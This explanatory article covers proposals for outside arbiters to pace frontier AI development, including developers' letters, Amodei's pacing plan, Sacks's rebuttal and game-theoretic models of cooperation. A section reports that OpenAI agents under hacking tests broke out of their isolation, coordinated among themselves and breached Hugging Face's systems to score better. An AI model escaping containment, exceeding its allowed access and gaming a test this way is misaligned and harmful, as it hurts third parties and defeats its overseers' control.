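# Third-party arbitration and government oversight of advanced AI, and the doubts about voluntary cooperation

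## The rivalry between AI developers and the idea of an outside arbiter

Third-party arbitration of artificial intelligence (AI) is the proposal that someone other than the competing companies should find out how each company is developing its systems, decide what each may do next, and enforce those decisions. The proposal responds to competition among a handful of companies, backed by governments, that are building more capable AI systems as fast as they can. Many of the people doing this work now say publicly that everyone would be safer if development slowed, but that no company can slow down alone without falling behind. If they are right on both counts, good intentions inside any one company will not solve the problem, and some outside party has to.

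A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models. *Racing* means developing capabilities as fast as possible, regardless of the state of safety work. *Pacing* means deliberately limiting development to a speed that safety work can match; a pause, or temporary stop, is the extreme case. An *arbiter* is a third party whose findings on what developers have done, or may do, bind those developers, either because they agreed to accept the findings or because the law requires them to.

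### The developers and what they compete for

The best-known frontier developers are American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, used to work at OpenAI; Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, argued in a September 2026 post that OpenAI and Anthropic hold a duopoly by market share, revenue growth and model capability. The post appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). But Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece, puts Meta's open models, which anyone can download and run, only about four months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies also release open models, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described them in July as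 closing the gap.

These companies compete for customers, researchers, chips and data centres, and for the investment to pay for them. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), and had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Yet neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has ever made an annual profit, according to Townhall, and OpenAI was on track to lose about $14 billion in 2026. Such companies depend on investors who expect them to be at the front next year, and a slowdown puts that expectation at risk. Governments add to the pressure because they increasingly treat leadership in AI as a matter of national competitiveness, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

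Safety work uses the same researchers, chips and time as building more capable models. It includes testing a model for dangerous abilities, monitoring its behaviour, securing the computers it runs on, and *alignment*, the effort to make a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Assigning researchers to alignment and chips to safety tests leaves fewer of both for developing the next model. Time is even scarcer, because a rival can sell its model during the month a company spends checking a finished one. The work is also far from done. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

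Speed and safety do not always conflict. Sacks argues that trading some power for reliability is good business, because customers already penalize developers whose models behave unpredictably, and a developer whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face huge liability. That is probably true of products. It is less clear that the same pressures apply to models a company uses only internally, such as the one that caused the trouble in July 2026, because no customer sees how they behave.

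### The attack on Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced and their internet access supposedly cut off. The models worked as *agents*, carrying out long tasks on computers without a person directing each step. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Those figures come from *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* by Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company, but they were trying to get a better result on the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*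 by Avcioglu (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

The damage was small, but the way events unfolded alarmed people. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, and went to law enforcement, before OpenAI connected the activity with its own testing. OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its teams had seen models under test reach the open internet as early as May, and that early signals could have prompted a quicker response (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI describes the intrusion as the most severe of its kind that it has identified, and says that it first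 saw the matter as a security problem and only later as an alignment problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of fast development, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of state laws on frontier AI called such behaviour a warning shot.

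Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, leaves open whether the year's hacks came from an uncontrollable technology or from ordinary negligence across the industry. The difference matters because a company can fix negligence on its own, with better barriers and closer monitoring. The attack by itself also proves nothing about rivalry, because a developer with no competitors could have run the same test behind the same weak barriers. It changed the debate because loss of control had now happened, in a mild form, at a leading company. A week after the disclosure, the developers' own staff claimed that competition stands in the way of a remedy.

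### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of three short paragraphs. One copy carries 1,171 signatures; the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, as did Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon.

The signers are concerned about the automation of AI research. Their companies believe they may be close to having AI systems design and train new AI systems, which is called *recursive self-improvement*. If each generation speeds up the making of the next, capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Society may then need to slow development to gain time. But the signers write that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow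 down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of all frontier development at once. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause, with a third party's support when the time came, rather than a pause itself. According to Nolan, a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want a neutral arbiter, backed by government, that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

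Beyond that, the signers agree on little. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

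Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios, so it was not a staff revolt against management. Anthropic had already suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that its peers agreed and somebody could enforce it. The letter is therefore good evidence of what people inside these companies expect of their rivals, but weaker evidence that their own company could not act differently, since "we cannot stop unless the others do" is also a convenient belief for a competitor.

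### Amodei's essay

Anthropic had long responded to competition by trying to show that careful development can succeed commercially, so that rivals would copy it. Amodei calls this a race to the top. On 12 September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that this strategy was no longer enough, and that the industry must also improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up.

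He gives two reasons. First, he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems help build their successors. His second reason is the attack on Hugging Face. He acknowledges that it hurt nobody and cost little, but thinks a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could have done catastrophic damage. He estimates that within six to twelve months, such a group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He presents this as a worry rather than the result of a calculation, and it should be given only that much weight. He adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

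He uses "pacing" to mean that training and technical progress continue, but companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of that time, whereas they can learn a lot from current ones. He also thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

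The plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. The most immediate is *embedded evaluators*. Each frontier developer would give a team from an outside organisation ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei names METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, as a suitable candidate, and has committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for anyone else.

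The next step is coordination among developers in democratic countries on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes what developers might agree to. They could set checkpoints, so that a model that reaches a certain ability, such as breaking into software at a given success rate, must pass certain alignment tests before anyone develops or deploys it further. They could also restrict the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Some of this would need the government's help, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

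In the last, global step, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China, as far as compliance can be verified. Amodei does not want the United States to lose its lead because of the slowdown, and he pairs this step with continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

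The essay supports both regulation and voluntary cooperation. Amodei calls regulation of all US frontier developers the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes. But laws take time, so he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei (2026) had outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still holds there that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

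Altman agreed with the September essay and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators on the same terms. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and that both Anthropic and xAI were raising or preparing to raise large sums for more capable systems. Governments were less receptive. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* saw the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto. Other critics suspected *regulatory capture*, in which companies influence the rules, or the officials who enforce them, to their own advantage. Townhall argued that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can easily absorb but start-ups cannot.

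### Two questions

The dispute is over whether rival AI developers would keep a promise to slow down if nobody could make them, and who could make them if they would not.

Sacks thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic are the frontier, so they can agree to slow down if their unreleased models frighten them. He sees no need for new regulation, or for evaluators to police companies that are behind them. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature on the letter that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. The two claims can both be true, since Sacks means a joint decision by two companies and Gao means a decision by one. But a joint decision lasts only while each company believes the other is keeping to it and both can tolerate what the rest are doing. If the followers really are about four months behind, two leaders who paused for longer than that could lose their lead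 to companies that had not agreed to pause.

The outside arbiters that might compel AI developers to cooperate differ mainly in how much power they would hold. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, covered much of this range. In its different versions, developers pause under public pressure alone, by mutual agreement, when a single auditor finds that any one of their models has failed its tests, or because the law requires it. The mildest candidate today is a private evaluator, which establishes the facts and leaves the consequences to others. The framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have every frontier developer engage at least one. A supervised industry body would go further. Developers would fund an organisation that writes and enforces rules for its members, overseen by a government agency. A government regulator would act under its own legal powers, and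 Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a cabinet-level agency of this kind. Under public ownership, the state would take over development, which would end the rivalry between companies in that country but not the rivalry between countries. To address the latter, some propose an international body to which states would answer. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, trusts neither companies nor governments with the decision and would give it to a citizens' assembly representative of humanity as a whole.

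## The argument that voluntary cooperation breaks down

If rival developers would keep a promise to pace, nobody would need to build any of these arbiters. The argument that they would break it has five premises:

1. A developer gains by racing while the others pace.
2. The others do not notice in time.
3. Nobody can punish the cheat enough to make cheating unprofitable.
4. An agreement does not bind outsiders and newcomers.
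5. Today's leaders cannot bind the boards, investors and governments that come after them.

A party *defects* if it races while others keep to an agreement. The other premises hardly matter unless defecting benefits the defector. Even if it does, an agreement can still last as long as the parties catch defectors quickly and punish them enough to make them regret it, so the argument requires only that either detection or punishment fail. The last two premises concern people who never signed the agreement, and who could make it fail even if every signatory kept to it.

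### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pace or to race. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for A and then for B.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by pacing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they paced, which makes this a *prisoner's dilemma*. It can arise even if neither company is reckless, and a promise alone to pace does not help, because it doesn't change the payoffs in the table.

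Suppose the payoff for racing while the rival paces falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because customers avoid a system that its maker rushed or a court fines the company. A developer that expects its rival to pace now does best by pacing too (3 against 2), while one that expects its rival to race still does best by racing (1 against 0). Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. Pacing is stable in it if each side trusts the other enough. If A thinks that B will pace with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from pacing and p + 1 from racing, so A should pace when p is more than one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff from racing is 3p + 1, which is higher than 3p however much A trusts B.

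Much of the dispute about arbiters is about which of these games the developers are playing. In an assurance game, a third party that shows each company what the other is doing may be enough, but in a prisoner's dilemma, someone must also change the payoffs.

### Whether racing pays

The usual evidence that companies gain by racing is the money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies in an outright race for market share and investors' cash. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts them with the scientists of the 1975 Asilomar conference, which helped keep DNA research from outpacing knowledge of its risks. On this view, commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, even if scientific rivals may be able to. The article's example is the Boeing 737 Max. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid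 the airliner's limitations, and people died as a result. The case shows that competition can override safety even at a company with a great deal to lose from a crash, but it is little evidence about whether pacts hold, because Boeing had no pact with Airbus to break.

The fullest treatment of the question is *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), in which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked when competing AI companies would invest enough in safety. They reason that a company that cuts its safety work to gain speed improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to do the same. But this assumes an advantage to being first, and they acknowledge that there may be none. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research, and it knows more about what customers want and what regulators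 will allow. Some scholars argue that these benefits often outweigh those of arriving first.

That literature is about ordinary products. Recursive self-improvement would be different, because a developer whose models help build their successors could turn a small lead into a large one before anyone had time to copy it. In 2019 Askell and colleagues called the case for a race with a definite finish speculative. It is less speculative now that Amodei and others report that recursive self-improvement is beginning, though they are describing their own laboratories. But Holland & Knight recount that OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, so a leading company can evidently pause alone for a while and survive. The premise is plausible for long slowdowns but weaker for short ones.

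### Catching a defector in time

Developers choose whether to cooperate again with every training run, so a company that cheats now can lose its rivals' cooperation later. A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how far this helps sustain cooperation. Suppose B notices A's cheating only after k rounds, and then races forever. Let d, the *discount factor*, be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a developer values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now.

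A developer that always paces earns 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − d) in total. One that cheats earns 4 for k rounds and 1 in every later round, worth (4 − 3dᵏ)/(1 − d). Pacing is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4 − 3dᵏ, which simplifies to dᵏ ≥ 1/3.

With d = 0.8, a lag of four rounds gives 0.41 and a lag of five gives 0.328, just below a third. So the agreement can hold with a lag of four rounds but not five. Honest pacing is worth 15 in total, while cheating is worth 13.9 if the rival notices after four rounds and 15.1 if it notices after five.

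In this model, impatience alone does little to undermine cooperation. A company that values next year's payoff at nine-tenths of this year's would keep the agreement even if cheating went unnoticed for ten years. But d also reflects the chance that there will be a next round, and the agreement can fail if that chance is low. If the contest has an even chance of ending after each round, d is at most 0.5, and a two-round lag in detecting cheating is already too long. Askell and colleagues likewise argue that very rapid progress would make the rivalry more like a game that the companies play only once. Otherwise, they think one-shot games tend to be too pessimistic, because players who expect to meet again have a reason to build trust early.

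The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares pacing AI with arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but did not prohibit underground tests, which they could not. Later treaties capped missiles because satellites could count them. An AI system's rate of self-improvement cannot be counted this way, and a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is building a new model or answering requests for recipes. The difficulty of checking compliance has already held up talks on autonomous weapons, where some parties cited it as a reason to refuse strict rules, according to Askell and colleagues.

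The comparison holds for an observer without inside access. Information gets out of companies more easily than out of missile silos, because staff change employers and a release shows when a model is suddenly much better. But that evidence arrives late, and a company using its best models only to build better ones need not release anything. In July OpenAI took about a week to notice what its own agents were doing, so a competitor could hardly have noticed sooner. Some defection may also be unintentional, because a company that misjudges the danger can spend too little on safety.

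Rivals may also see cheating where there is none. Askell and colleagues point out that there may be no clear line between keeping and breaking an agreement to develop AI responsibly. This makes B's policy of racing for ever after one offence dangerous, because a single misunderstanding would permanently end cooperation. A more forgiving policy would let cooperation continue after a mistake, but a rival could exploit it by cheating.

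### Punishing a defector

Without an arbiter, the main penalty developers can impose on each other is to start racing too. In the table this threat is credible, because a company whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. But suppose both companies think a full race would be worse than falling behind, so that the 1 becomes −1. A company whose rival races would then rather keep pacing. The rival knows this, so the threat doesn't deter it. The companies most afraid of a race are therefore the least able to deter one by threatening to join it. Game theorists call this situation *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

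Customers and courts can also punish AI companies. David Sacks relies on them when he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic already face heavy liability for a damaging cyberattack. European law takes a similar approach. From 9 December 2026, it treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove negligence (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

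Askell and colleagues give reasons to doubt that pressure from customers and courts is enough. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, many of the people it harms are not buyers, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. The last problem is the most serious here, because a developer that runs a small risk of a disaster costing far more than it owns has no financial reason to care how much more. Companies are also liable only for harm, so one that races and happens to cause none pays nothing. The premise that nobody can punish a defector is therefore too strong for everyday failures, which customers and courts do punish, but close to right for catastrophic ones.

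### Conditions that ease the dilemma

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to something in the game. *High trust* raises p, the probability one developer assigns to the other pacing. Altman's promise to admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic could raise p if each company then learns what the other has done. *Shared upside* raises the payoff of 3 that each developer gets when both pace. Joint safety research does this when both companies can use the results.

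*Low exposure* raises the payoff for a company that paces alone above 0. Developers could agree beforehand to share the winner's profits, so that coming second would not be ruinous. *Low advantage* lowers the payoff for a company that races alone. Suppliers could reserve early access to the newest computing hardware for developers that meet safety standards. *Shared downside* lowers each company's payoff when both race below 1. A takeover of the internet like the one Amodei fears, for example, would harm every developer's business at once.

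In the assurance game, A needs to believe that B is more likely than not to pace. Small changes to the payoffs can lower the required probability from one-half to one-third. Joint research would do this if it raised the payoff for pacing together from 3 to 4. Cutting the lone racer's payoff from 2 to 1 would have the same effect, as would raising the lone pacer's payoff from 0 to a half or lowering the payoff when both race from 1 to a half.

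The prisoner's dilemma is harder to change. It becomes an assurance game if the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2, or if the reward for joint pacing rises above 4. Greater fear of a mutual race turns it into chicken instead, in which a developer confident that its rival will pace does better by racing. Askell and colleagues exclude games of this sort from their claims about trust. That exclusion matters in 2026 because the developers' employees and chief executives have expressed shared alarm more plainly than anything else, and alarm alone does not make it safe for any of them to slow down.

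When one company shows more trust in a rival, the rival has reason to return it, and suspicion spreads in the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore suggest that rivals open themselves to scrutiny gradually, so that neither would gain much by cheating at any one step. Close competition makes this harder, because a company with a rival just behind it gains more from a small increase in speed. Askell and colleagues also stress that companies that cooperate on safety can still compete in everything else.

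Their paper counts against the view that a race to the bottom is inevitable, but it does not show that companies can escape one on their own. They argue that drug makers, who also profit from being early, do not abandon safety because regulation, liability, industry rules and customers have together made failures expensive. Most of that pressure comes from outside the companies.

### David Sacks's challenge

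In a post on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar until March, told OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead" and slow down, arguing that as the two leaders they need nobody's permission. The post, which Townhall (2026) reproduces at length, notes that both companies say recursive self-improvement is widening their lead. Sacks writes that demanding their preferred regulation as a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail. He argues that slowing down will earn them goodwill for the next conversation about regulation, and that the public will otherwise know their talk of danger was a bid for regulatory capture.

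This is a good test of sincerity. Two companies can watch each other more easily than twenty can, and the further ahead they are, the less they lose by pausing. But Sacks leaves a legal problem unresolved, since he tells the two to agree while accusing them of wanting to form a cartel. He also views the danger quite differently than they do. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he says of the fears about AI that "this is becoming a panic". If he is right, racing is not much worse than agreeing on a pace, so there is hardly a dilemma to solve.

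The best reply is that the other companies would catch up. By one estimate, they are about four months behind. At their current speed, they would draw level in four months if the two leaders stopped, or in eight if the leaders continued at half speed. Either way, the leaders would gain only four months of extra time for safety work, whereas Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. After that, the leaders would have to speed up again or let companies that promised nothing build the most capable models.

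Followers may be slower than this calculation assumes. If they advance partly by copying the leaders, as Askell and colleagues say late entrants can, they will have less to copy when the leaders slow down. Alberto thinks other companies will struggle to catch OpenAI and Anthropic. Some followers might also slow down as they near the frontier. In The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, says that alignment could become "the gating factor for scaling" as his company gets closer, but nobody could hold Meta to that prediction.

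American followers are at least subject to American law. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* claims that the US government could already require domestic companies to pace, with little setup time and essentially no further preparation. It has no such power over Chinese developers, and Sacks himself writes that China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. He presents this as a fact that any plan must take into account, but it also counts against his own advice, because a slowdown by two American companies does not bind China either.

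The strength of this argument depends on how much a lead is worth. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Between states, that would put the reward for racing alone far above 4. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead must be in, how large it must be and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If a few months' lead decides little, both countries can give some of it up. Sacks is therefore right that the two leaders could begin a short slowdown without new regulation, and the case for an arbiter begins when their lead runs out.

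### Later boards, investors and governments

Even if every developer sincerely promises to cooperate, different people may be in charge when the time comes to keep the promise. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. The directors in office when such a project appears will decide whether it is careful enough to deserve help, whatever OpenAI intended in 2018.

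Investors may press those directors to reject restraint. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Homeland Security News Wire expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars each. People who buy at such prices are paying for growth, and they may object to a slowdown that the founders agreed to before the sale. Holland & Knight lists fiduciary duty, directors' obligation to serve the company and its shareholders, among the legal risks of a pacing agreement. A board can still lawfully choose restraint, since it can reasonably conclude that a catastrophe would be bad for shareholders, but the duty gives a reluctant board a respectable reason to leave the agreement.

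A company's board can partly bind its successors by writing a commitment into the company's charter or into a contract with penalties for breaking it. A law would bind every later board. But a later legislature can repeal a law, and a president who wants to win the AI race can decline to enforce it, so an arbiter given its powers by one government could lose them under the next.

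## What formal models say about restraint without an arbiter

The payoffs determine whether the two-developer game is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. A better model would derive those payoffs from what the companies earn and risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), economists at MIT and Columbia University, attempt this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which appeared less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. They ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow AI research to a safe pace without government intervention. Their answer depends mostly on how much danger racing poses to the companies themselves.

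### A race against a moving threshold

Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety, which represents alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, advances on the same scale at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and the companies cannot speed it up. A disaster can happen only when the more capable company is ahead of safety. It could then happen at any time, and would permanently end both companies' profits. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

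Until a disaster happens, a company with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where α measures how much a company gains from its own progress and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume α is larger than β, so both companies profit when both advance. In their model, pacing means moving along the safety threshold at speed g, which is close to Amodei's use of the word.

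In the simplest version, the danger beyond the threshold is a constant *hazard rate* λ, roughly the chance of a disaster per year. (Where the danger grows with the distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh work with an equivalent constant rate.) A company that paces for a year instead of racing ends the year with 1 − g less capability than it could have had. If its rival keeps racing, this costs it (1 − g)α in the logarithm of its profit. If its rival slows down too, the cost is only (1 − g)(α − β), because the company also escapes the harm that the rival's progress would have done it. Slowing down pays when the danger avoided exceeds the cost, so these two costs are the cutoffs between three regions:

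- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If λ is between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

"Stable" means that the strategies form an *equilibrium*, in which neither company can gain by changing its strategy if the other doesn't change. Fudenberg and Koh apply this test to every position in the race, including those where one company is ahead.

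### A worked example

As an illustration, let α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, with a discount rate r of 0.25 and time measured in years. Each company's profit rises by about 22% in a year when both race and by about 11% in a year when both pace. The cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.25.

Suppose the companies start level with each other and with safety. If they pace forever, each earns 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 6.67 times its current annual profit, whatever the hazard. If they race forever, each earns 1/(r − (α − β) + λ), or 10 times its current annual profit at a hazard of 0.05 and 5 times at 0.15. Joint pacing is therefore at least as good as joint racing once the hazard reaches 0.1.

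That comparison uses joint payoffs, but whether pacing is an equilibrium depends on what one company could get by starting to race. Here, a company that does so sets the hazard by itself, because the hazard depends only on whichever company is ahead. If its rival sees this and immediately races too, the first company gets 5, the value of joint racing at a hazard of 0.15, so it does better to keep pacing, which is worth 6.67. As long as each company can see the other's progress, comparing the joint payoffs is therefore enough to determine whether pacing can last.

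Racing can also be stable. If a company is level with a rival that will race regardless, slowing down makes no one safer, because the rival's models will create the danger anyway. A leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, but only until the rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival draws level, and then races, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. That 1.5% loss is enough to make the leader race. In the worked example, racing stays stable up to a hazard of 0.25. Above that, a leader would slow down even if its rival did not.

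This last result seems to contradict the game of chicken, in which fear of a race leaves the more frightened company exposed, but the two games make different assumptions about who causes the disaster. In chicken, disaster takes two racers, and a company that races alone wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lone racer causes as much danger as two would, and is itself one of the victims. Their account fits better if the feared disaster is a single AI model escaping its developer's control, while chicken fits better if the disaster comes from two companies rushing to beat each other.

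### What a third party would have to do

In the middle region, the companies face something like an assurance game, so a third party may only need to help them change course together and show each what the other is doing. A mediator with good information could do that without the power to punish.

Below the lower cutoff, the third party has to compel the companies to pace together, because they would earn more by racing and so have no agreement for it to protect. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the companies do not regret the outcome, though other people may. Fudenberg and Koh's companies count a disaster only as lost profit, so a hazard that is low to them can be appalling by other measures. At a hazard of 0.05 a year, the companies in the example prefer to race, although ten years of racing carries a 39% chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier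 to sustain if the companies took any of society's losses into account, as liability law tries to make them do.

Faster safety research would also help, because the companies would give up less growth by keeping to its pace. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.1, and a hazard of 0.05 would lie in the middle region. A government that paid for enough alignment research might therefore not have to force the companies to slow down.

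Even in the middle region, helping the companies cooperate does not always make them safe. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when r + λ is less than α, as it is in the example at a hazard of 0.15, the companies can do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. A mediator working for the two companies might arrange this. It would need some duty to the public, or to a safety standard, to insist on pacing instead.

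The pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe can also require the leader to give up its lead. A company that is behind races until it draws level, and the leader waits for it if the gap and the danger make waiting worthwhile. With only two companies, a lasting slowdown begins when the follower catches up, because it then has its own reason to pace. The reply to Sacks was about a race with more companies, in which a slowdown by the two leaders was expected to last only until others caught up.

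Restraint without an arbiter works only if safety is not too far behind. At a hazard of 0.15, two evenly matched companies that have already passed the threshold will pause if safety needs less than about 15 months to catch up. If it needs longer, they keep racing, because by waiting they would lose growth while their existing models still endangered them. So the same two companies could keep to a slowdown that began early but reject one that began late.

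### Hidden progress

So far, each company has seen the other's progress immediately. Real developers have internal AI models that are better than anything they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A company that secretly starts racing gains a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead because the rival can match its speed but cannot close the gap. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a cheat that was caught went back to the same payoff as everyone else.

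At a hazard of 0.15, secret racing is worth 5 if the rival notices immediately, 5.73 if it takes a year and 7.09 if it takes three. Pacing is worth 6.67, so it survives a lag of up to about 2.4 years. Other hazards give other limits:

| Hazard per year | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Stable if progress is visible | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.00 | 6.67 | racing | none |
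| 0.12 | 5.88 | 6.67 | both | 0.9 years |
| 0.15 | 5.00 | 6.67 | both | 2.4 years |
| 0.20 | 4.00 | 6.67 | both | 5.9 years |
| 0.30 | 2.86 | 6.67 | pacing | any |

With a lag of three years and a hazard of 0.15, both companies would still prefer to pace together, but each would gain by cheating. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and an outsider could end it without punishing either company by cutting the lag to one year. Fudenberg and Koh similarly suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could make pacing sustainable in more cases by tracking what a company has built but not released.

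Developers usually release their models within months, which is under the limit of 2.4 years, but that limit depends on the parameters. If α, β, the hazard and the discount rate were all three times as high, it would be about nine months, and near the lower cutoff it falls to zero. Evaluators also cannot bring about pacing by themselves. Fudenberg and Koh find that with any lag, however short, mutual racing remains possible at every level of danger, so a company that expects its rival to race may race whatever the evaluators report.

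The model also uses the lag to represent both the time a capability stays hidden from the rival and the time before its owner deploys it, when it earns nothing and endangers nobody. The attack on Hugging Face came from models under test inside OpenAI, which suggests that hidden capabilities can be dangerous before they are deployed. They can also be useful before then, if a company uses them to build their successors. In this model, the danger would discourage cheating and the usefulness would encourage it, so it is hard to say which way leaving out both effects biases the result.

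### Assumptions that the industry does not meet

Other simplifications more clearly make restraint look easier than it would be. Fudenberg and Koh give both companies the same top speed, so being ahead never helps a company move faster. Under recursive self-improvement it would, and cheating would be more tempting than in their model. They also leave out everyone but the two companies. A third developer that raced would take the lead and remove the reason for the other two to pace.

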